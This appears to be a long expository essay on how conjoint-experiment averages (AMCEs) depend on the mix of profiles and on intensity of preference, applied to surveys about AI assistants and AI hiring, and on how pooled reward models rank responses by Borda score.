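If half the tasks are high-stakes, the effect of asking is +10, and the researchers report that people like an assistant to ask. If only 10 per cent are high-stakes, the effect is −6, and they report that people prefer it not to ask. The sign changes when a quarter of the tasks are high-stakes.

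Real tasks may be far from evenly split between high and low stakes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers almost a million actions by AI agents that use the company's models, and only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible. If those were the high-stakes tasks, the effect of asking would be −9.7. The 0.8 per cent figure is rough because it comes from one company, an AI model classified the actions, and the irreversible ones include ordinary actions such as emailing a customer. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, and Anthropic expects agents to spread to fields where more is at stake. But the share of high-stakes tasks would have to grow about thirtyfold before the effect became positive.

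Unlike the attributes in the earlier assistant survey, stakes are always the same for both assistants in a pair, because both face the same task. Wang, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments*, call such a feature a context variable. It has no AMCE of its own because it can't favour one assistant over the other. It matters only through interactions, by changing the effects of other attributes.

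The five-value study contains an example, although it concerns the choices of AI models, not people. Mitic and colleagues compared the oldest and newest model in each of six families. From oldest to newest, the share of autonomy choices fell by an average of 22 points in low-stakes dilemmas and by less than 1 point in high-stakes ones. An audit that used only high-stakes dilemmas would therefore have found almost no change on average. These figures are rough, because each model made at most 42 usable choices at each level of stakes.

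### When the mix makes no difference

Let $\tau(c)$ be the effect of asking first in combination $c$ of everything else in the task. If one study weights the combinations by $p(c)$ and another by $q(c)$, their AMCEs differ by

$$\sum_c \tau(c)\,\big[q(c)-p(c)\big].$$

If asking has the same effect in every combination, $\tau$ is a constant and comes out of the sum. Both sets of weights add up to 1, so the difference is zero. The mix therefore matters only when the attribute interacts with something whose frequency changes. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022) point out in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* that researchers can't comfortably assume attributes don't interact. If they never did, people could evaluate each attribute separately and researchers wouldn't need a conjoint experiment.

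The condition applies to probabilities, not utilities. As in the logit example from the first section, the same gain in utility changes the choice probability less when one option is already well ahead. An AMCE can therefore depend on the mix even if every attribute adds a fixed amount to utility.

### The uniform default

Most researchers give every level of an attribute the same chance of appearing. De la Cuesta and colleagues call the resulting average the uniform AMCE. They contrast it with the population AMCE, which weights each combination by how often it occurs in a target population of profiles, such as the politicians in office. The two are different estimands, so a larger sample doesn't bring one closer to the other.

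When Hainmueller and colleagues introduced the AMCE, they recommended the uniform distribution as a default, but they also wrote that researchers should always justify their weights convincingly. Most researchers seem to have used the default without justifying it. De la Cuesta and colleagues reviewed 59 articles, mostly in political science, and found that 88 per cent used uniform distributions for all attributes. By their count, fewer than 4 per cent gave a theoretical reason for their choice in the main text, and they accepted even a footnote about a single attribute.

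### Women who run for Congress

The most instructive example is a reanalysis of a 2019 study by Ono and Burden about whether American voters discriminate against women. The study showed each of its 1,583 respondents ten pairs of candidates and asked them to choose one from each pair. It described the candidates by 13 attributes, including gender, party and position on abortion. Some pairs were running for president and others for Congress. Being a woman lowered a presidential candidate's chance of being chosen by 2.42 percentage points but made almost no difference for candidates for Congress.

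Many of the survey's hypothetical candidates were very unlike real politicians. Two thirds of the Republican candidates were neutral on abortion or in favour of abortion rights. De la Cuesta and colleagues could classify only three of the 296 Republican members of the 115th Congress (2017–2019) that way. They collected data on the members' attributes and asked what the survey would have found if its candidates had resembled real Republicans or Democrats.

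| Mix of candidates for Congress | Effect of being a woman (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | −0.09 | −1.71 to 1.48 |
| Like Republican members | −1.98 | −3.54 to −0.42 |
| Like Democratic members | +5.69 | 4.13 to 7.25 |

The near-zero average hid a disadvantage for Republican women and an advantage for Democratic women. Splitting the original results by party would have revealed little of this, because party accounts for less than a fifth of the difference between the uniform and Democratic estimates. The rest comes from many attributes that each contribute a little, such as views on military spending. For presidential candidates, gender hardly interacted with anything, so the estimates barely changed.

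The last two intervals in the table are too narrow to describe the uncertainty in the original data. De la Cuesta and colleagues fitted a model to Ono and Burden's data, treated it as the truth, and simulated new experiments with realistic candidates. The intervals show how precise such an experiment would be if the model were right. When they reweighted the original answers instead, the effects for Congress had the same signs but much wider intervals. With both offices combined, the estimates were −2.87 for the Republican mix (−6.39 to 0.63) and +2.84 for the Democratic mix (−0.20 to 5.87), and both intervals included zero. The reanalysis is good evidence that the uniform result is a poor guide to real candidates for Congress, but weaker evidence about the size of the effect in either party.

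### Three ways to use a realistic mix

The most direct remedy is to show people realistic options. Researchers measure how often each complete combination of attributes occurs and draw profiles from that joint distribution. They then compare profiles with and without the feature of interest, giving more weight to profiles whose level of that feature is unusual given everything else in the task. This method needs no assumptions about how attributes interact, but it needs a lot of data. For members of Congress, de la Cuesta and colleagues had to infer expertise from committee seats and popularity from margin of victory, and they found no usable data on character.

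Drawing from the joint distribution also fails if two features always occur together. If every private assistant on the market asks first, the survey will never include a private assistant that doesn't, so it can't measure the effect of asking first among private assistants. Researchers can avoid this by giving each version of the attribute they are studying equal odds and drawing only the other attributes from the real distribution. De la Cuesta and colleagues used this mixed design for the estimates in the table and recommend it when researchers are interested in only one or two attributes.

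Often researchers know only how common each feature is on its own. They can then draw every attribute independently, at its real-world frequency, and estimate the effect by simple subtraction. This works if there are no interactions between three or more attributes. To see why, let $x$ be 1 if an assistant explains itself and $z$ be 1 if it keeps data private, and suppose that the effect of asking first is $\beta+\gamma x+\delta z$. Its average is

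$$\beta+\gamma\,P(x=1)+\delta\,P(z=1),$$

which depends only on the separate frequencies. If the effect also includes a term $\theta xz$, the average includes $\theta\,P(x=1,\,z=1)$, and the researchers need to know how often the two features occur together. They can test for such terms, but a survey needs to be large to detect them. Independent draws also still produce some strange profiles.

The third remedy works for surveys that are already finished:

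1. Fit a model of the choices that includes every attribute, every interaction between two attributes of a profile, and interactions between the two profiles' levels of the same attribute. (A candidate's age may matter more when the rival is much younger.)
2. Find the real-world frequency of each level.
3. Start with the effect of the feature when every other attribute is at its baseline level, and add each of its interactions multiplied by the frequency of the level concerned.

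This again assumes that there are no interactions between three or more attributes, and it reduces precision. The loss can be severe when individual answers are weighted without a model. If half the tasks in a survey were high-stakes and the target is 10 per cent, each high-stakes answer gets a weight of 0.2 and each low-stakes answer 1.8. The standard formula, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, then gives an effective sample size of 61 per cent of the original. If ten independent attributes needed the same adjustment, it would fall below 1 per cent. The two-way model loses less precision because it doesn't require each full combination of attributes to appear in the data, but de la Cuesta and colleagues still recommend choosing the mix before the survey whenever possible.

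No method of weighting can provide information about options that the survey never showed.

### Hiring by AI

The conjoint experiment on AI hiring from the first section, *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, can be used to check how much a realistic mix would matter for AI. Its respondents were 1,919 US job seekers, and the levels of each of its six attributes were equally likely to appear. The attributes were who decides, whether there is an explanation, the share of qualified applicants whom the system wrongly rejects (10, 20 or 30 per cent), the option of a human evaluation from the start, a human review after a rejection, and an independent audit for bias.

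| Change to the system | AMCE (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of the AI alone | 28.7 | 27.3 to 30.1 |
| AI screens and a human decides, instead of the AI alone | 25.7 | 24.4 to 27.1 |
| Human review after a rejection | 15.6 | 14.5 to 16.7 |
| Human evaluation available from the start | 12.9 | 11.8 to 14.0 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 | 11.8 to 13.9 |
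| Independent bias audit | 6.8 | 5.8 to 7.9 |

Reducing wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 per cent was worth 28.5 points, about as much as involving a human.

Error rates in real hiring systems surely aren't uniformly distributed, but this hardly affects the results. Between the lowest and highest error rates, the value of a review after rejection changed by 0.1 points, and the values of the explanation, the audit and the early human evaluation changed by about 1 point or less. Involving a human was worth 28.5 points at an error rate of 10 per cent, 28.9 at 20 and 23.9 at 30, so any mix of these three rates will give an estimate between about 24 and 29 points.

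The results also depend on how often a human is involved in the decision, which was the case for two thirds of the systems in the survey. The audit was worth 2.9 points more with a human than without. If every system left the decision to the AI alone, the audit's AMCE would fall from 6.8 to about 5, and if every system involved a human, it would rise to about 8. The review would stay between about 14 and 16.5 points, well ahead of the audit. Only the order of the explanation and the early human evaluation, which are nearly tied, could change. The explanation is worth about 2 points less when the AI decides alone and about 1 point more when a human is involved.

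Interactions are harder to measure than average effects. If an analyst splits a sample in half and compares an effect between the halves, the margin of error for the difference is about twice that for the effect in the full sample. In the hiring study, the margin of error is 1.1 points for the value of a review and 2.1 points for the difference in that value with and without a human. The interactions of human involvement with the review and with the explanation were statistically significant on the probability scale but not in a logit model. The probability scale is the relevant one for predicting choices under a new mix of options, but the logit results suggest that the utility of these two features may not depend much on whether a human is involved.

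The researchers do not report how the review, the early human evaluation, the explanation and the audit interact, and these interactions could matter more. A review after rejection may be worth less to someone who can have a human evaluation from the start. Suppose it were worth 22 points without that option and 9 with it. Because half the systems in the survey have the option, the survey estimate would be the average, 15.5, which is close to the actual estimate. In a market where every system offered the option, a review would be worth only 9 points. The researchers have published their data, so anyone could test for these interactions.

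One stable result is puzzling. Respondents valued the option of a human evaluation from the start just as much when a human already made the decision as when the AI decided alone. Perhaps they wanted a human to look at their application without the AI's advice, or they may have counted each system's features without imagining how it would work.

### Attributes that compete for attention

If respondents do count features, the result depends on which features the survey lists. Fu and Li (2024), in *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment*, argue that a survey directs attention to the few attributes it mentions, so each one affects choices more than it would in real life. In their model, a person's opinion of an option is a weighted sum of its attributes, and the weights add up to 1, so each attribute gets more weight when fewer are listed. The model predicts that an attribute's effect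 will shrink, or even reverse, as researchers add others, and Fu and Li report support for this in existing data and in their own experiments.

Fu and Li mention a study in which voters punished corruption in a survey but did nothing when they received the same information about their own mayor. The Swiss citizenship study from the previous section seems to contradict their argument, because its survey answers closely matched real votes. Fu and Li explain that its respondents considered almost the same attributes as the real voters had.

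The hiring survey is much less like the real decision, because its respondents learned nothing about the pay, the job or the employer. A human decision-maker may well be worth 29 points when people compare two hiring systems but have little influence on where they apply. Reweighting can't correct for this, because the survey never varied pay. Researchers would have to add the missing attributes or compare the answers with real applications.

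### When nobody knows the mix

Members of Congress are easy to count, but nobody knows what AI systems will be like in five years or what people will use them for. A uniform distribution is a guess, perhaps as good as any other, and it depends on arbitrary decisions about which levels to list. If the researchers in the hiring study had split "AI decides alone" into two levels, for two kinds of AI, half of the systems shown, rather than a third, would have left the decision to the AI.

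It is better to state several possible mixes and report the AMCE for each. De la Cuesta and colleagues do this with a 2017 study by Peterson, who asked how much voters rely on a candidate's party when they know other things about the candidate. The survey always gave the party and a random selection of other facts. We have no real-world distribution of how much voters know, so the team considered a low-information scenario, where each other fact appears 20 per cent of the time, and a high-information scenario, where it appears 80 per cent of the time. Belonging to the respondent's own party was worth 61.8 points in the low-information scenario (59.1 to 64.6) and 38.4 in the high-information one (35.1 to 41.7). Reweighting the original answers gave almost the same estimates. The candidate's positions on abortion and government spending accounted for more than three quarters of the difference.

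Party matters a great deal in both scenarios, but how much depends heavily on what else voters know. A survey about AI could also report its results for several scenarios, one based on current use and others in which agents handle more money or medical decisions. Researchers should choose the scenarios before they see the results, so that they can't pick the one that supports their view.

The right scenario also depends on the purpose. A company that wants to predict which assistant will sell should weight tasks by how often customers do them. A regulator may care most about the rare tasks that can cause serious harm, and should not let common tasks such as sorting photos outweigh them.

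Sometimes knowing where the conclusion changes is enough. In the stakes example, a developer only needs to know whether the share of high-stakes tasks is above or below a quarter. Even that may be unnecessary if the assistant can tell which tasks are high-stakes. If it asks only in those, it gains 30 points there and loses nothing elsewhere, for an average of $30s$. This is higher than the $40s-10$ from always asking, as long as the mix includes any low-stakes tasks.

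## Does a positive average effect mean that most people agree?

A positive average effect does not mean that most people agree. An AMCE averages over people as well as options, and someone who decides mainly by one feature moves the average more than someone who uses that feature only to break ties. A feature that most people dislike can therefore have a positive AMCE if the minority who like it care about it more. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* warns of this possibility and credits the point to three political scientists, whose work started a debate about whether the AMCE is useful for studying elections.

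### Five voters and four candidates

*What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik, 2022) contains an example that Imai (2020) reproduces in *Conjoint Controversy*, a set of slides about the dispute. Five voters rank four possible candidates, each of whom is a man or a woman (M or F) and a Republican or a Democrat (R or D).

| Rank | Voters 1, 2 and 3 | Voters 4 and 5 |
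|---|---|---|
| 1 | MR | FD |
| 2 | FR | FR |
| 3 | MD | MD |
| 4 | FD | MR |

Three of the five voters rank MR above FR and MD above FD, so they prefer the man to the woman within each party. If these voters were asked whether they would rather have a man, other things being equal, a majority of 60 per cent would say yes.

A conjoint experiment would instead show them pairs of candidates. There are six possible pairs.

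| Contest | Voters 1, 2 and 3 | Voters 4 and 5 | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR against FR | MR | FR | 3 to 2 |
| MR against FD | MR | FD | 3 to 2 |
| MD against FD | MD | FD | 3 to 2 |
| MD against FR | FR | FR | 0 to 5 |
| MR against MD | MR | MD | 3 to 2 |
| FR against FD | FR | FD | 3 to 2 |

In the four contests between a man and a woman, the men get 3 + 3 + 3 + 0 = 9 votes and the women get 11. When two men compete, all five votes go to a man, and when two women compete, all five go to a woman. That makes 14 votes for men and 16 for women. Each candidate takes part in three contests with five voters, so the two men could have won 30 votes between them, and so could the two women. The AMCE of being male is

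$$\frac{14}{30}-\frac{16}{30}=-\frac{1}{15},$$

or about −6.7 percentage points. Most of these voters prefer men, and yet being male lowers a candidate's average chance of being chosen.

The contest between the Democratic man and the Republican woman explains the result. Voters 1, 2 and 3 like men, but they like Republicans more, so they vote for the woman. Voters 4 and 5 like Democrats, but they like women more, so they vote for her too. The majority votes against its gender preference whenever that conflicts with its party preference, but the minority never does.

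Computing the effect for each voter gives the same result. For each of the first three voters, men win four of their six possible victories and women win two of theirs, so the effect of being male is +1/3. For each of the other two, men win one and women win five, so the effect is −2/3. The minority's effect is twice as large, which makes the average negative, at $(3\times\tfrac13-2\times\tfrac23)/5=-\tfrac1{15}$.

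### The AMCE as a Borda count

These counts of victories are the Borda scores described in the first section. A person's score for an option is the number of rivals they rank below it, and the option's total is the sum over everyone. Abramson and colleagues proved that the AMCE of a feature is proportional to the difference in Borda score between options with the feature and options without it, provided that researchers draw every attribute independently and give its levels equal odds. In the example, men have an average score of 1.4 per voter and women 1.6. The difference is −0.2, and dividing it by the three rivals each candidate faces gives −1/15 again.

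Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2023), in *Supplementary Materials for "Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes"*, extended the result to any profile distribution. Three of the four had introduced the AMCE nine years earlier. They replace the Borda score with an expected Borda score, in which a common rival counts for more than a rare one. If there are $Q$ possible profiles, the expected score of profile $x$ for person $i$ is

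$$g_i(x)=Q\times\Pr(\text{person } i \text{ ranks a randomly drawn rival below } x).$$

The proof is short. The chance that person $i$ picks $x$ over a random rival is $g_i(x)/Q$, by definition. Averaging $g_i$ over all the profiles that have level $a$ of an attribute, weighted by how often their other attributes occur, gives a score $G_i(a)$ for the level itself. The AMCE is the difference between two such averages, taken over $N$ people:

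$$\text{AMCE}(a_1,a_0)=\frac{1}{NQ}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[G_i(a_1)-G_i(a_0)\big].$$

The attributes within a profile can be correlated in any way, but researchers must draw the two profiles in a pair independently of each other. Every profile then meets the same mix of rivals, so one score can describe how well it does. If a survey only ever paired a man with a woman from the same party, the Democratic man would never meet the Republican woman, and men would get 60 per cent of the votes. (For the five voters, the formula gives −1/20 instead of −1/15, because independent draws sometimes produce two identical candidates, and the example leaves those pairs out.)

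### What intensity means in a ranking

Both sides of the dispute say that the AMCE combines the direction of people's preferences with their intensity. This is true only if "intensity" means how many competing options a feature helps an option beat.

Suppose someone wants an AI assistant to keep data private above all, then to ask before acting, and only then to explain itself. They will choose any private assistant over any that is not private, whatever else the two do. If every level is equally likely to appear, this person's AMCEs are 50 percentage points for privacy, 25 for asking and 12.5 for explaining. Utilities of 4, 2 and 1 for the three features and utilities of 400, 2 and 1 would both rank the eight possible assistants in this person's order, so they would produce the same choices and the same AMCEs.

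The effects also depend on what else is in the survey. If the designer drops privacy from the list, the effect of asking doubles to 50 points, although this person wants it no more than before.

A ranking can still give some evidence of how strongly someone holds a preference. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (2024) describes an argument by the economist Eric Maskin that the number of candidates a voter places between two others carries some information about how strongly the voter prefers one of them, and that an election rule may use it. Someone who ranks six worse-equipped assistants above one that shares their data probably cares about their data. But this inference depends on all six being among the options, and the survey's designer chooses the options.

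### How large an effect would prove a majority?

The intensity that an AMCE can reflect also has an upper limit. The sociologist Flavien Ganter (2021), in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*, argues that the AMCE mixes preferences with the composition of the survey, such as the number of levels an attribute has. Ganter shows that an AMCE cannot exceed $1-1/L$ for an attribute with $L$ equally likely levels, because both profiles sometimes have the same level and the attribute then can't decide between them. The limit is 50 percentage points for an attribute with two levels and about 67 for one with three.

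No individual effect can be larger than the ceiling, so the share of people who lean towards a feature must be at least the AMCE divided by the ceiling. For a feature that is either present or absent, only an AMCE above 25 points guarantees that a majority leans towards it.

None of the effects in the AI hiring experiment meets this standard, assuming that its designers drew the two systems in each pair independently. Human review after a rejection had an AMCE of 15.6 points out of a possible 50, so at least 31 per cent of the job seekers must have leaned towards it. Having a human decide on the AI's suggestion, rather than leaving the decision to the AI alone, had an AMCE of 28.7 out of a possible 67, so at least 43 per cent must have leaned towards that.

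A result of 15.6 points could come from 35 per cent of people who choose solely on the basis of the feature and 65 per cent who are slightly against it, by about 3 points each. That is hard to believe for human review, because few job seekers have a reason to object to it, so most of them probably did want it. But this conclusion relies on what we know about job seekers. The AMCE would not justify the same conclusion about a feature that some people have good reason to dislike, such as an assistant that interrupts them.

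The same ceilings affect comparisons between attributes. On the raw figures, a human decision looks nearly twice as important as a review (28.7 against 15.6). As shares of the maximum possible effect, the figures are 43 and 31 per cent, which makes a human decision look about 1.4 times as important.

### The reply: elections count votes

Abramson and colleagues concluded that the AMCE is of little use for the questions political scientists care about, since it can't establish what most voters prefer. Bansak and colleagues accept the mathematics but reject the conclusion. In their view, the AMCE was meant to measure a feature's effect on a candidate's expected vote share, not what a majority prefers. The estimate applies to an election with the same kinds of candidates and voters as the survey. It holds whatever form the voters' preferences take, because a vote share is an average of individual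 choices. In the example, being male lowers a candidate's vote share by 6.7 percentage points on average.

They add that a majority preference can be about something trivial. Suppose that the 90 per cent of people who are right-handed would vote for a right-handed candidate if the candidates were otherwise identical. That majority might be larger than the majority for any policy. But real candidates always differ in other ways, and hardly anyone would vote for a worse candidate because that candidate was right-handed. The AMCE of being right-handed would therefore be close to zero, which describes its role in elections better than the 90 per cent majority does.

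They also point out that medicine relies on averages of this kind. If a drug saves a few lives and gives many people a headache, its average effect on long-term health can be positive even though most patients are slightly worse off. The comparison is partly fair, but a trial can measure health on a scale that means the same for every patient. A forced choice records only which option a person chose, so someone who would be ruined by the wrong option adds no more to the count than someone who firmly prefers blue to green.

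Both camps have reviewed what researchers want to know, but they looked at different kinds of studies. Bansak and colleagues left out conjoint studies because they wanted to know what election researchers study when they use other methods. Of the 82 articles on voting they reviewed, 87 per cent used vote shares, or an individual's chance of voting for someone, as a main outcome, which shows that vote shares are worth estimating. Ganter reviewed 61 articles that used forced-choice conjoint experiments, and classified 52 as asking purely about people's preferences, nine as mixed, and none as asking only how a feature affects who gets selected. Almost all 61 reported AMCEs or figures derived from AMCEs, which suggests that most researchers who estimate AMCEs want to learn about preferences rather than vote shares.

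Imai, who commented on both papers at a conference, thought that everyone agreed on what the AMCE is but disagreed about which quantity is useful, and that the answer depends on the application. That seems right, so researchers should say which quantity they need before they collect the data.

### From a survey to a real vote

Even someone who wants a vote share needs the survey to resemble the real choice. In *Taking the con out of conjoints and other musings*, the political scientist Macartan Humphreys (2026) lists six conditions under which an AMCE would equal the effect of a real attribute on real votes. One is that the attributes don't cause each other. If power makes politicians corrupt, a survey that varies power and corruption separately will miss part of the effect of power. In one of Humphreys' calculations, the AMCE is zero and the real effect is 30 points. Two other conditions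 are that people vote sincerely and that an attribute affects votes only through what voters learn from it. The latter fails if a rich candidate uses their wealth to buy votes, because the survey can't capture that effect.

Humphreys' broader point is that a conjoint experiment measures the effect of information. It can establish how people respond to reading that an assistant asks before acting, but not how they respond when it interrupts them six times a day.

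Respondents may also infer one feature from another, as with explanations and truthfulness in the second section, so a positive AMCE doesn't even prove that anybody wants the feature for its own sake. An abstract example from Humphreys can be adapted to AI systems. Suppose that a system is good if it is both accurate and secure, regardless of who built it. All systems from large companies are accurate, and half of them are also secure. Of the other systems, a third are accurate, and three quarters of those are secure. Respondents know all this and choose the system that is more likely to be good.

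| What the survey tells them | Large company: chance of being good | Other: chance of being good | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only who built it | 50% | 25% | +25 |
| Also that it is accurate | 50% | 75% | −25 |
| Also that it is accurate and secure | 100% | 100% | 0 |

These people seem to favour, oppose or ignore large companies depending on what else the profile contains, and they have no opinion about large companies in themselves.

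### Other quantities to estimate

Several other quantities can be estimated from paired choices, and they give quite different answers for the five voters.

| Quantity | Question it answers | Result for men |
|---|---|---|
| AMCE | How does being male change a candidate's average vote share? | −6.7 points |
| Marginal mean | What share of the vote do men get against all rivals? | 47% |
| Average feature choice probability | What share do men get against women? | 45% |
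| Average component preference | How far is that share from an even split? | −5 points |
| Probability of winning | How many contests against women do men win? | 75% |
| Fraction who prefer the attribute | How many voters prefer men? | 60% |

Only the last two favour men. Both apply a majority rule at some point, and the other four are averages of votes.

Marginal means are common in research on AI policy. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a conjoint experiment on how the public wants AI to be regulated, uses them as its main result. They are practical because each level gets its own figure and nobody has to choose a baseline. A marginal mean above 50 per cent means that people chose profiles with that level more than half the time. This is easy to mistake for majority support, but a minority with strong views can produce it.

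The average component preference is Ganter's alternative to the AMCE. It uses only pairs in which the attribute differs, takes the share of choices that went to profiles with a given level, and subtracts one half. If there are several rival levels, it averages over them. This removes the AMCE's ceiling, which depends on the number of levels. The measure also needs little data. Ganter simulated experiments in which 2,000 respondents each saw a single pair. For attributes with two or four levels, the estimates from one experiment missed the true values by about 1 to 2.5 points on average, with almost no bias. However, for an attribute with two equally likely levels, the average component preference equals the AMCE exactly when researchers draw the profiles independently. It describes average preferences more cleanly, but like the AMCE, it cannot distinguish a majority from a minority with strong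 preferences.

The average feature choice probability compares only two levels at a time. marginaleffects' *Conjoint experiments*, a tutorial for a statistics package, attributes it to a 2024 paper by Abramson and others, and calculates it for part of a survey about immigrants. Respondents chose applicants who spoke fluent English 62 per cent of the time and applicants who had used an interpreter 45 per cent of the time, so the AMCE is about 17 points. When respondents chose directly between the two kinds of applicant, they picked the one who had used an interpreter only 36 per cent of the time, 28 points less often than the fluent speaker.

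A direct comparison can even have the opposite sign to the AMCE. Among the ten people in the first section, the sometimes-asking assistant won 70 per cent of its contests and the always-asking one won 60 per cent, so an AMCE would favour asking sometimes, although the always-asking assistant won their direct contest. The direct comparison agrees with the majority here because the assistants differ in only one attribute. When they differ in two, it may not, as the example of the five voters shows.

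### Who wins, and how many agree

Estimating the probability of winning requires a model. To calculate it, an analyst has to know which candidate would get more votes in every possible contest between a man and a woman. With eight two-level attributes, there are more than 16,000 such contests. A survey of 1,000 people who complete 20 tasks each would supply about one answer per contest, which is too few to show which candidate the majority prefers.

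Bansak and colleagues suggest fitting a logit model to everybody's choices, using it to predict the vote share in each contest, and then counting how many contests the man wins. They tested this on 1,001 simulated voters who each judged ten pairs, with eight attributes and 2,304 possible candidates. The typical error was less than one percentage point, even when the voters' preferences included three-way interactions that the model left out. This was only one set of simulations, and the method may be less accurate with real voters. Researchers can check such a model by grouping similar predictions and comparing the predicted vote shares with the actual ones in each group. Its accuracy for individual voters is a poor guide, because even a perfect model will be wrong about 45 per cent of voters in a contest that splits 55 to 45.

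The fraction of people who prefer an attribute is much harder to estimate, because the analyst has to classify each person as for or against it from only a few relevant choices. In the same simulations, estimates of this fraction were badly wrong and always too close to one half.

Suppose that 90 per cent of people lean towards an assistant that asks first, and choose it in 60 per cent of the pairs where only one of the two asks. The other 10 per cent choose it in 40 per cent of such pairs. An analyst who has five relevant choices from each person and classifies people by the majority of the five will misclassify 32 per cent of them. The estimated share in favour will be about 65 per cent instead of 90. Adding respondents won't help, because the errors come from inconsistency in each person's answers. The analyst can use other people's answers to improve the classification, but this requires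 assumptions about how people differ. Later sections discuss models that make such assumptions.

Researchers also disagree about what it means to prefer an attribute. Bansak and colleagues count a person as preferring men if they choose the man in more than half of all contests between a man and a woman. Abramson and colleagues count only contests in which the two candidates are identical apart from gender. Bansak and colleagues object that this discards nearly all the data. With ten two-level attributes, only 10 of the 1,023 possible rivals to a given profile differ from it in exactly one attribute. They add that candidates in real elections never differ in only one respect, so under this definition we could learn nothing from actual votes about what voters think of gender or party.

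To learn people's all-else-equal preferences, it is better to skip the conjoint experiment and ask them directly whether they would rather have the feature. This takes one question, and Bansak and colleagues also recommend it.

An AMCE near zero is also ambiguous, because it could mean that nobody cares about the attribute or that strong preferences cancel out. For the five voters, the AMCE is −6.7 points, although gender changes each voter's choices by at least 33 points. *A Formal Test for Attribute Attendance in Conjoint Experiments* proposes a measure called average effective attendance, which scores how much each respondent's choices depend on an attribute level, from 0 to 1, and averages the scores. It would distinguish an attribute that people ignore from one about which they have strong but opposing preferences, but it wouldn't show how many people are on each side.

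### Which quantity does an AI designer need?

A company that sells an assistant in a competitive market usually needs to know the vote share, because every customer counts the same, winning a majority brings no extra benefit, and rival products differ in many ways at once. If the five voters were customers, the company should choose the option that gets 16 votes, whatever the majority prefers. The survey should use realistic rivals, for the reasons in the previous section, and let people choose neither product, since real customers can.

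Choosing a default setting is different. When a developer decides whether an assistant should, by default, ask before acting, nothing else about the product changes. Bansak and colleagues consider such all-else-equal comparisons irrelevant to elections, but the developer is making one, so the share of people who prefer each setting is the natural thing to know. The objection about handedness is also much weaker here. If 90 per cent of users mildly prefer one setting and the rest can switch it off in a second, the developer should go with the 90 per cent, however trivial the matter. A direct question will identify that majority more reliably than a conjoint experiment.

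Majorities also matter in claims about public opinion. A regulator who says that most people want human review of AI decisions can't rely on a positive AMCE or a marginal mean above one half. If the public will vote on two complete proposals, the regulator needs each one's probability of winning. The five voters would choose the man in three of four contests despite his lower average vote.

None of these quantities is enough when a decision could seriously harm a few people. Suppose that 5 per cent of users are blind and can't use an assistant without a screen-reader mode, and that the mode makes the layout slightly worse for everyone else. A majority would vote to remove it. The AMCE gives the blind users more weight than a vote does, but only up to the ceiling of 50 points each, so they contribute 5 per cent of 50, or +2.5 points. If the mode makes each of the other users just 3 points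 less likely to pick the assistant, they contribute −2.85 points, and the AMCE is negative.

A designer in this position needs to know how much the feature is worth to each group. The designer could ask what people would give up for it, such as money or time, or whether they would stop using the product without it. The AMCEs of two features can't show how much of one people would trade for the other, as *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* notes about its own results. Even with good answers, the designer would still have to decide how to weigh an hour of one person's time against an hour of another's. That decision is easy in this case, because one group would be unable to use the product while the other would only find it a little less neat.

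## What does a reward model learn from the pooled comparisons of people who disagree?

A reward model trained on everybody's comparisons gives each response one score, which must represent all the annotators. This works if they all have the same utilities. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) lists several proofs that fitting a Bradley–Terry model recovers the true utilities when a single such model produced the choices.

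When annotators disagree, there is no single set of utilities for a reward model to recover. The order in which it ranks responses depends on how many choices each response wins, so it combines people's preferences in much the same way as an AMCE. Many alignment researchers would like the score to reflect the average utility people get from a response, but in general it doesn't, and it may not even put the responses in the same order.

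### Scores that rank by wins

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a pooled reward model ranks responses by their Borda score. The proof allows people to disagree in any way, but it assumes that annotators compare every pair of responses equally often, that data is unlimited, and that the model can give each response any score.

The proof is short in the form used by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*. Let $p(a,c)$ be the share of choices that response $a$ wins against response $c$, and let $r(a)$ be its fitted score. At the best fit, no small change to any score reduces the loss, which gives one equation for each response:

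$$\lambda\,r(a)+\sum_c\sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big)=\sum_c p(a,c).$$

Here $\lambda$ is a small penalty that stops the scores from growing without limit, and a response counts as winning half the time against itself. The right-hand side is the number of wins in the data, which is the Borda score. The left-hand side is $\lambda t+\sum_c\sigma(t-r(c))$ with $t=r(a)$, which is the same increasing function of $t$ for every response, so a response with more wins must have a higher score $r$.

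If the ten people who ranked three assistants earlier always choose according to their rankings, the fitted scores without a penalty are 0.31 for the assistant that sometimes asks, 0 for the one that always asks and −1.24 for the one that never asks. These scores predict that the sometimes-asking assistant beats the always-asking one 58 per cent of the time, but six of the ten people prefer the always-asking one. Three scores can't match the results of all three contests, so the fit matches each assistant's total wins but not the individual results.

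Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. Suppose the six people who like the always-asking assistant best pretended to prefer the never-asking one to the sometimes-asking one. The sometimes-asking assistant would then win only 8 of its 20 contests, and the always-asking assistant would come first with 12.

The scores rank responses by average utility if (apart from a technical condition) people's deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every response and are independent between responses. This is plausible when the deviations are careless mistakes, but not when they are disagreements about values, because some responses divide people far more than others.

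Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its annotators come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The reward model therefore gives information about the grant a low score, and training makes the chatbot mention it less. Most students are slightly better off, but the few who need the grant may not find out how to pay for college.

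### A distribution instead of a score

To detect disagreement of this kind, Siththaranjan and colleagues developed distributional preference learning, which gives each response a whole distribution of possible scores. In one version the distribution is normal, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and the model predicts

$$P(a\text{ preferred to }b)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right),$$

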